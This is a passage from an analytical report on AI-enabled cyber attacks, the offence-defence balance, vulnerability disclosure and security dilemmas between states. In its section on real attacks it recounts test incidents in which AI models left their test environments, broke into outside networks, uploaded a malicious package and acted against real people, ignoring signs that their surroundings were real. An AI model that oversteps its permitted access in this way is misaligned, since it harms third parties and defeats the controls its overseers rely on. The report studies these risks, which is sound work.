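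By early 2026 there was more evidence of real use, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still attributed it to security analyses by AI companies. Governments have since added their own evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use ready-made tools, originally for security testers, that let an AI model, often a cheap open-weight one, plan and run an attack. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect.

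There is less evidence on states. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese government hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen, a consultancy, sells cyber services to the US government and urges it in the same report to invest in AI for attack and defence, so its account needs independent confirmation.

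Some attacks on real systems had no human attacker. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during security tests. Most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide their actions.

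A July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, required more skill. Booz Allen describes a model that found previously unknown vulnerabilities, left its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. AISI, a government tester, also had an accident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI's agents had internet access during a cyber test and, in a small number of runs, took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later.

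These accidents are in one respect better evidence than the ranges, because nobody had designed the networks for a model to break into. They show that some real defences fail against the models, but they are little evidence of how much damage the models could do, because nobody had asked the models to do damage outside the test.

### Damage so far

The clearest public case of disruption is an attack on the European Commission that a spokesman called an "AI-generated cybercampaign". The Commission detected it on 22 October 2026. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and other personnel systems for more than ten days. Some of this disruption may have come from the Commission's decision to take several services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence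 of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the attackers were still unknown.

This is far less damage than NotPetya did. The shipping company Maersk, only one of NotPetya's victims, spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

The statistics do not yet show a surge in successful attacks either. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not seen attackers exploit more flaws, although software makers were finding and repairing many more. The NCSC's "marked rise" three weeks later need not contradict this, because attackers who already break into companies can start using AI to do it, which raises the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. The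 NCSC's observation may also be an early sign of an increase that the totals do not yet show.

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about the effect of AI on cyber operations: "The timeline is not years, it is months". *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) says the warning was about models capable of major attacks that could overwhelm governments' and companies' defences. Less than six months later, the results on Zero Energy partly bore out the warning, though on a small, undefended network. The alliance did not say how soon anyone would use such models to do serious damage.

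Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. It also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in cyber operations by then. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes much of the danger to years of saving money on technology, which has left old weaknesses for AI to find. Ransomware already hits hospitals and fuel suppliers without AI, so the ransomware forecast could come true without attacks becoming more damaging.

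### The sceptical case

Sceptics doubted the power of cyber attacks long before today's AI models. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that no cyber attack had ever been an act of war. Following the war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, Rid held that an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end, and serve a political purpose. No known attack met all three conditions, and few if any met the first. Rid classed cyber attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which states have practised for centuries.

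John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that violence need not kill anyone to be an act of war, since bombing an empty factory is one. Cyber attacks can also contribute to deaths. In 2025 a London hospital trust found that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. Premise 4 does not depend on whether cyber attacks count as war, because large enough sabotage can do strategic damage either way.

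A cyber attacker has to work inside a system that someone else built and controls, and stay hidden until the attack takes effect. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that this forces a trade-off between speed, intensity (how much harm an operation does) and control (over the target system and the effects). It takes time to learn an unfamiliar system well enough to damage it, and an attacker who hurries makes mistakes that expose the operation or spoil its effect. An attacker who wants a larger effect has to reach better-guarded machines, which is slow, or let malware spread by itself, which is hard to control.

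| Operation | Speed | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Slow: work began by 2005, about four years before the main damage | About a tenth of one plant's centrifuges | High over the damage, but the malware leaked |
| Attack on Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Slow: the attackers spent at least six months in the networks | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | High |
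| NotPetya, 2017 | Faster: at least ten weeks from the first altered software update | About $10 billion of damage | Low: it spread to many countries, including Russia |

Maschmeyer studied Russia's five major disruptive operations in Ukraine, including the two in the table, and found that the trade-off had limited the strategic value of all of them. Five operations from one conflict are a small sample, and a state with different aims might have accepted different compromises. But unlike counts of attacks, the theory explains why a well-funded intelligence service with years of access to Ukrainian networks achieved so little politically.

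Sceptics have made similar points about AI. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several security experts on the summer's test incidents. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne rejected the reasoning that because AI can hack everything, it will control everything and kill everyone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, criticised Anthropic's Dario Amodei for warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into so many machines, stay there or escape law enforcement.

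Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was no chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running elsewhere, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. This is a good reason to doubt that a frontier model could spread through home computers, but a person can still use one to attack someone else, because the model can stay in a data centre and work over the network. Johnson also quotes Matt Hartman, a former US cyber security official, who wants developers to monitor their agents and restrict what they can do. Such measures would prevent many accidents, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model can ignore them.

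### Whether AI loosens Maschmeyer's trade-off

AI's clearest effect is on speed. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra learned an unfamiliar network and built the tools to break into it in less than a day. This kind of learning is a large part of what slows human attackers. Attackers may still have to wait for an administrator to log in or for a supplier to send out an update, as Russia did with NotPetya. The AI-driven attacks the NCSC has seen were noisy, so the attackers gained speed partly by giving up secrecy. AISI has not tested whether a model can be both fast and quiet against defenders who respond. The NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

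The damage a single cyber operation can do depends largely on what its target controls, so even a highly skilled attacker cannot cause a blackout by hacking a dental practice. But if AI lets a group run five to ten times as many operations, the group can do more damage in total, especially if its victims provide services that many others need.

Physical sabotage of a particular plant is harder to speed up. Cooling Tower shows that a model can attack a simulated industrial system, but real plants have their own machinery, manual controls and safety devices. A model could learn about these from stolen documents, but it would be harder to know whether the attack would work. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested theirs first on real centrifuges of the type Iran used. An attacker with a good model still has to find or build similar equipment to test on, or risk a failure that reveals the operation.

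In principle, AI could give attackers more control over which machines their malware damages. Stuxnet followed fixed rules to recognise its target equipment. A model could examine each machine and assess whether it belonged to the intended victim, which might have kept an attack like NotPetya inside Ukraine. But a capable model is far too large to include in the malware. The malware would have to keep contacting a server running the model, and defenders could detect or cut that connection.

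The test incidents raise a more basic doubt about control. The models carried on despite evidence that they were on real systems, and such an attack would require them to recognize when they had reached a system they shouldn't attack. An intelligence service that directed a model at a rival's network would risk having it attack a neutral country's hospital instead. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, but nobody has shown publicly that an AI agent can run a destructive operation and confine the damage to its target.

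AI therefore eases the trade-off more for attackers who care little about control, such as ransomware groups, than for a government that wants to disable a specific air-defence network on a specific night. This fits the forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not fundamentally change their goals. In the near term, an increase in attacks of moderate intensity is more likely than precise sabotage on a strategic scale.

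### Influence operations

A state can also use AI to change people's opinions, which might have a political effect without damaging any computers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. One likely reason is that a covert chatbot has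 to wait for the subject to come up and cannot press the point without revealing its aim.

A foreign government would struggle to use the stronger method, because it would have to get many voters to talk to an openly persuasive chatbot. A 1-point shift in votes across most of the electorate could still decide a close election, but the experiment measured opinions on one policy.

### The level of harm reached

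By December 2026, attackers had used AI to steal information and to disrupt at least one large public administration. The evidence therefore shows damage, but only at the lower end. No publicly known AI-enabled cyber attack has destroyed machinery as Stuxnet did or cost anything close to NotPetya's $10 billion. Attacks that destructive would be hard to miss because the victims' equipment or computers would stop working. Successful espionage is easier to hide, so AI may already have helped spies more than the public record suggests.

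Fear of AI-enabled attacks has had some political effect. Britain has committed £130 million to an AI-based search for vulnerabilities and the first stage of a national network of defensive agents. But the government is responding to attacks it expects, and premise 4 requires evidence that AI can do the damage as well as evidence that governments fear it.

An attack on the scale of NotPetya seems possible with AI, perhaps for more groups than could have managed it in 2017. The best reason to think so is that models can now write exploits themselves, whereas NotPetya's makers relied on one that had leaked from one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies. Attackers would still need a way into a great many networks and enough unpatched machines. They would also have to be willing to cause that much indiscriminate damage, which most criminals have little reason to do and which could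 bring retaliation against a state.

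## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The models that could write the exploits for another NotPetya can also find and repair the flaws those exploits would use. How much damage AI does therefore depends partly on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Strategists call the relative ease of attacking compared with defending the *offence-defence balance*. They developed the idea for armies and borders, asking, for example, whether tanks helped invaders more than defenders.

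### Ways of measuring the balance

A claim that AI favours attackers means little unless it specifies whether the balance is measured by what each side has to spend, how often attacks succeed, or how much damage they do. These measures can give different results. Suppose a criminal group spends $10,000 on attacking 1,000 companies, which together spend $50 million a year on security. It breaks into five of them and takes $200,000 from each. The group did very well on cost, since it made 100 times what it spent, but the defenders did well on the success rate, since 99.5 per cent of the companies kept the group out. The damage, $1 million, is only 2 per cent of what the companies spent on security, though it might ruin the five victims.

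Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that analysts can assess the balance only between particular adversaries, not for a technology alone, by comparing an operation's value to each side with its cost. The cost depends mainly on how well an organisation manages complicated software. A bank that lists its computers and updates them weekly is a hard target, while a town council that runs the same programs without such a list may be an easy one. In her case study of Stuxnet, Slayton concluded that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders. Both sides probably valued the outcome at about a hundred times what they spent, so cost is unlikely to have decided what they did.

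Slayton's objection is a little weaker now that AI models can supply some of the skill that organisations lacked when she wrote. A town council with a good model can get expert advice on its network. But it still has to know which computers it owns, and someone has to agree to switch off the payroll system for an afternoon while staff update it.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine what happens when both sides invest more. In a land war between small armies, the defender cannot cover a long border. If both armies grow, the invader gains at first, because it can send more troops through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border, further growth helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect software to follow a similar pattern. If both sides search a program only a little, they rarely find the same flaws,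 so most of the flaws the attacker finds remain unrepaired. As both search more thoroughly, the defender eventually finds nearly every flaw the attacker does.

AI makes searching for flaws much cheaper for both attackers and defenders, so it should have roughly the same effect as a large increase in investment. On this argument, attackers would gain first and defenders later, assuming defenders repair the flaws they find.

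### A model of search and repair

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker finds a share *p* of them. A defender, searching independently, also finds a share *p*, and fixes a share *q* of those before the attacker can use them. The defender has then fixed a share *pq* of the flaws the attacker found, which leaves the attacker with 100*p*(1 − *pq*) usable ones.

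| Share of flaws each side finds (*p*) | Usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds (*q* = 1) | Usable flaws if it fixes 30 per cent (*q* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 | about 10 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | about 43 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | about 66 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better searching by both sides first helps the attacker and then hurts it, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect. If the defender fixes only 30 per cent, the attacker keeps gaining. The number of usable flaws peaks at *p* = 1/(2*q*), where *p* is the share of flaws each side finds and *q* is the share of its finds that the defender fixes. If the defender fixes less than half of what it finds, that peak is never reached, and better searching always helps the attacker. Even a defender that fixes 90 per cent ends up worse off when both sides go from finding a tenth of the flaws to finding nine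 tenths, because the attacker then has 17 usable flaws out of 100 instead of 9. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the defender makes repairs, since a fix counts towards *q* only if it arrives in time.

Slow repair also reduces the benefit of a defender's other advantages, such as being better at finding flaws. Suppose the attacker and defender search independently, the attacker finds 50 per cent of the flaws, and the defender improves from finding 50 per cent to finding 90 per cent. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, this improvement cuts the share of flaws the attacker can use from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. If it fixes only 30 per cent of those it finds, the share falls from about 43 per cent to about 37 per cent.

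The model also assumes that the two sides search independently, which is less realistic when both use similar AI models. If both found the same half of the flaws, the attacker would have none left if the defender repaired everything it found, and 35 if it repaired 30 per cent. Overlap thus helps defenders, provided they repair what they find. It also shortens the time a flaw stays secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often as AI models improve.

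Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives some evidence of how quickly *p* has risen. It reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark called CyberGym at the start of 2025, and over 85 per cent in 2026. Raising *p* from 20 to 85 per cent in the model above reduces the attacker's usable flaws from 16 to 13 if defenders repair every flaw they find, but increases them from 19 to 63 if defenders repair only 30 per cent. Language models may find a smaller share of the flaws in ordinary software, because a benchmark has to use flaws that are already known.

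### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software received access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

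In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged the project in October with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access.

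Outsiders can follow only one part of the work, Anthropic's own search of open-source software. A dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firm reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
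| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

More than half of the reported findings, 3,225, went to maintainers without an outside check, partly because some maintainers had asked to see everything. These findings may include false alarms.

The security company VulnCheck judges the results much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger lists a further 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the findings they knew about. Using Anthropic's figure of 629 fixes, the share is about 12 per cent. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's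 total includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report, and points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

Both percentages are far below the 50 per cent at which the model starts to favour the defender, but neither is a fair estimate of *q*. The ledger had grown by 4,613 entries since early September, so many of the reports were only weeks old. The number marked as fixed rose by just 15 in the same eight weeks, which looks very slow given that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch in May. However, Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so some fixes may be missing.

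False alarms also make the repair rate look worse than it is, because a report that maintainers rightly reject gives attackers nothing to use. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, so either curl is unusual or the unchecked reports are much less reliable. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

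Maintainers have to spend time even on reports that turn out to be wrong. Several asked Anthropic to slow down, and since late October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had welcomed the discoveries but found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

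Companies that maintain their own code do much better at patching it. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it reported from its test. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a firm's code and proposes repairs, used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to firms being able to change their own programs at once, whereas open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer. This supports Slayton's argument, since firms and volunteers had similar models but very different capacities to act on the results.

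### Flaws recorded, repaired and exploited

The rest of the software industry has also found many more flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 in the CVE system, the standard public catalogue. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck credits AI-assisted searching with most of what the company is seeing. Glasswing's direct share is small, since VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's entries (about 0.5 per cent) to Anthropic.

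Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so more entries do not mean that software has become less safe. But the increase includes serious flaws. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

Large suppliers are also fixing more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 630 in July and nearly 1,000 in September, and by then it had issued more patches in 2026 than in the previous two years combined (The Stack, *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released*, 2026). In October it fixed over 1,400, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). These fixes protect only the customers who install them.

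By VulnCheck's count, the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, which seems to be good news for defenders. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher concluded in July that AI was helping people more to find flaws than to exploit them, because attackers had used only about 1 per cent of the flaws that AI had discovered. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two.

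But if attackers exploit the same share of flaws as the total grows, they exploit more of them. At 1.4 per cent, they would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222. Google's researchers, who count far fewer cases, also found an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which raises the monthly rate by about two thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100 per cent.

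These counts are hard to reconcile with the statements of experts who said in early November that they had not seen attackers exploit more flaws. Each organisation sees only some attacks, and the share of flaws exploited may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use those published in the autumn. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, since NotPetya did most of its damage with a handful of techniques. The evidence to December 2026 does not show a decisive advantage for either side. Defenders have found far more flaws than before and repaired many of them where they own the code, but they have not yet reduced the number that attackers use.

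### What defenders have in their favour

A company should be able to find flaws in its own software that an attacker with the same model would miss. It can give the model its source code, the text its programmers wrote, along with design documents and tests. An outsider attacking a commercial product usually has only the finished program, which is much harder to read. This advantage does not apply to open-source software, because anyone can download the code. It may also shrink for commercial products as models get better at analysing finished programs.

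Developers can also let defenders use a strong model before attackers have a comparable one. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If anything, that estimate was too long, since GPT-5.5 had already appeared in April and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. Defenders therefore had at most about seven months before a comparable open-weight model appeared, and by then maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, defenders had even less of a head start in finding them, though the model's lead in writing exploits is better established.

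Automatic repair is the defenders' best long-term hope. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before they release it. A flaw that never reaches customers needs no patch, so widespread checking would reduce the 100 flaws with which the model begins. For software already in use, someone also has to confirm that the flaw is real and test that the patch doesn't break anything else, and then every owner has to install it. Anthropic had people review only about 6,000 of the first 29,000 possible flaws that its models found in open-source projects. AI could take over more of the checking, but a maintainer who accepts an untested patch risks adding a new flaw to thousands of other products.

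### What attackers have in their favour

A company has to protect every server because an attacker can choose where to strike and needs only one way in. AI makes it easy to try thousands of companies until one proves vulnerable. The usual reply is that an intruder normally has to take many further steps to reach anything valuable, and the defender can detect or block any of them. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, restricting what each account can do and keeping detailed logs all help against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Many of the security experts whom Johnson interviewed think that such familiar measures can contain most of the threat. That is plausible for a bank with staff who watch the logs at night, but much less so for a small firm that has never looked at its logs, and attackers who can choose their targets will pick firms of this kind.

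Some old systems cannot be updated. The maker of a hospital scanner may have gone out of business, and a factory may be unable to stop the line that an ageing controller runs. Defenders will fix almost none of the flaws in these machines, however good their AI models become. Owners can disconnect the machines from the internet or place a filtering device in front of them, which is quick but makes them less useful. AI models can also help programmers rewrite old software in *memory-safe* languages, which prevent common errors such as copying too much data into a fixed space, but this can take years where a regulator has to approve each change.

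Every fix also shows attackers where the old version was weak, and AI helps them use that information quickly, as the $1,000 attack on Firefox built with GLM-5.3 showed. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to attackers who quickly turned high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a flood of flaws unknown to the software's makers. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to search for new flaws.

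If so, releasing more patches could help attackers while customers are slow to install them. Automatic updates are the best answer, and browsers and phones already use them. Organisations that test each update before installing it take much longer. The credit-rating company Moody's says exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

To limit what attackers can learn, security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's makers and publish it only after a fixed period, traditionally 90 days. From January 2027 Anthropic will cut its period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45. A shorter deadline puts pressure on companies that would otherwise delay. But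 if a volunteer maintainer cannot meet it, the flaw may be published before it is fixed. Anthropic says it will agree to a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

### Who can least use the defensive benefit

Organisations that cannot repair their software quickly gain least from AI, even if someone gives them a free model. Anthropic offers free scanning to open-source projects that depend on a few volunteers, and suggests a repair with its reports where it can, but neither gives the volunteers more time. Hospitals, water companies and manufacturers have more money, but they often depend on equipment suppliers for updates and cannot easily interrupt their services. Local governments and small firms may have no security staff at all. Many of these organisations provide urgently needed services, which makes them attractive to ransomware groups.

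Access to the strongest models is also very limited. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The American government can also cut off defenders outside the United States. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations first, while partners abroad had to wait.

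Poorer countries are likely to be the last to benefit from AI in defence. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. General use is only a rough guide to use in security, but a country where few people use AI probably also has few who can use it to defend a power company. Open-weight models reduce these countries' dependence on American firms, though large ones are expensive to run.

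Even without any AI of their own, these countries benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a product, because users everywhere can install the fix. But an operator that still runs an unsupported version gets no fix, and a foreign supplier may be slow to repair a system that it sells to only a few small customers. Such operators would probably gain more from replacing old equipment and hiring someone to install updates than from access to a better model.

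## Security dilemmas and the idea of an AI arms race

Besides repairing its software, a government that fears AI-enabled attacks can build up its own ability to break into foreign networks, buy AI for its armed forces or help its companies train stronger models. These steps may protect the country, but they can also frighten a rival into taking similar ones, which may leave both countries less safe. Strategists call this the *security dilemma*.

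### How fear alone can make states arm

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces the dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their promises. Each state must protect itself, often in ways that endanger others. A householder can bar the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended. The dilemma can arise even when one side has hostile aims, since Jervis accepts that Germany built its own fleet to use against Britain.

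Even states that all prefer peace can end up arming. Jervis explains this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit. For states, staying at one's post means restraint and chasing a rabbit means arming.

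A worked example shows how much doubt it takes. The numbers are invented, but they follow Jervis's ranking of the outcomes:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is arming. Restraint is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, while arming is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is below one third. A state that puts the probability at 40 per cent therefore arms, because restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6. If the rival reasons in the same way, both arm and get 2, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each.

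An inspection can change the state's decision. Suppose inspectors visit the rival's AI facilities and correctly identify the work as civilian or military 90 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, the rival is arming in 40, and the inspectors wrongly report "civilian" in 4 of those and correctly report it in 54 of the other 60. A "civilian" report is wrong in 4 cases out of 58, so it lowers the chance that the rival is arming from 40 to about 7 per cent, and the state restrains itself.

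If civilian and military AI look alike, the inspectors can only guess, so their report leaves the chance at 40 per cent and the state arms. But in this example, the inspectors would only have to be right more than about 57 per cent of the time for a report of "civilian" to bring the chance below one third. A more mistrustful state that began at 80 per cent would need inspectors who were right about 89 per cent of the time.

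Jervis considers the fear of being exploited (the 0 in the table) the strongest cause of the dilemma. If being the only unarmed state were a little less dangerous, and so worth 1 instead of 0, a state would restrain itself whenever the chance of its rival arming was below one half. At 40 per cent, it would need no inspection. For AI, this is an argument for protecting power stations and hospitals even if an agreement with the rival seems possible, because a country that can withstand an attack can wait to see what the rival does.

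If a state would rather be the only one armed than live with mutual restraint, and would also rather arm than face an armed rival unarmed, it does better by arming whatever the rival does. Even perfect inspection would not change that. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation generally depends on the two sides expecting to deal with each other again. Whether AI rivals mainly want safety or supremacy therefore matters as much as whether they can inspect each other.

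### Jervis's four worlds

The dilemma is stronger in some circumstances than in others. Jervis asks whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a state preparing to attack looks different from one preparing to defend itself. The answers give four possible worlds:

| | **Attack has the advantage** | **Defence has the advantage** |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | "Doubly dangerous". *Nearest example: Europe before 1914* | A milder dilemma, in which peaceful states can often find compatible policies. *Example: most of history* |
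| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get some warning. *Hypothetical example: nuclear powers that rely on submarines, when submarines are easy to hunt* | "Doubly stable". *Hypothetical example: the same powers, when submarines are hard to hunt* |

The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and preparations for attack and defence look alike. A peaceful state cannot rely on defence, so it buys the weapons an aggressor would buy. Its neighbours cannot tell the difference and do the same. In a crisis, each side also has a reason to strike first, since waiting means fighting on worse terms. The dilemma is less severe if either condition changes. If defence has the advantage, a state can respond slowly to an ambiguous threat. If the preparations look different, peaceful states can buy defensive weapons and watch for a neighbour that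 does not.

How a state responds to a rival's weapons depends partly on how threatening they appear. A land-based nuclear missile can destroy cities in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so each new one threatens the rival's ability to retaliate. Submarine-based missiles are poorly suited to attacking other submarines, so in principle each side can build as many as it likes without forcing the other to respond.

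Leaders can also worsen a security dilemma by misjudging whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis argues that the military technology of 1914 favoured defence, and that Germany and France could each have made themselves secure. But their leaders thought attack had a large advantage and planned accordingly.

AI seems to belong in the top row, where preparations for attack and defence look alike. A model that finds flaws is equally useful for both, and the difficulty of telling civilian from military AI adds to the problem. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that the best warning of a cyber attack may come from inside the attacker's own systems, so a government that only wants to defend itself has a reason to break in. If the rival finds the intruder, it sees the access that an attacker would need. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine began with such access, so a government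 that discovers foreign spies in its power grid's networks cannot safely assume that they are only gathering information. Their intent is even harder to judge if they use an AI agent that can map a network and later damage it on a new instruction.

It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. The evidence on software up to December 2026 shows no decisive advantage for either. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that cheap drones and dense surveillance in Ukraine have made massed armoured assaults ruinous for the attacker, which favours defence. But *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI often favours attackers, especially against critical infrastructure and in biology. Governments that believe this may behave as Europe's did in 1914, even if it is false.

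### Whether "arms race" is the right term

In an arms race, two or more states build up their weapons unusually fast, each mainly because of what the others are doing. Ordinary modernisation, in which armies replace old equipment as better equipment becomes available, does not count, even if several armies do it at once.

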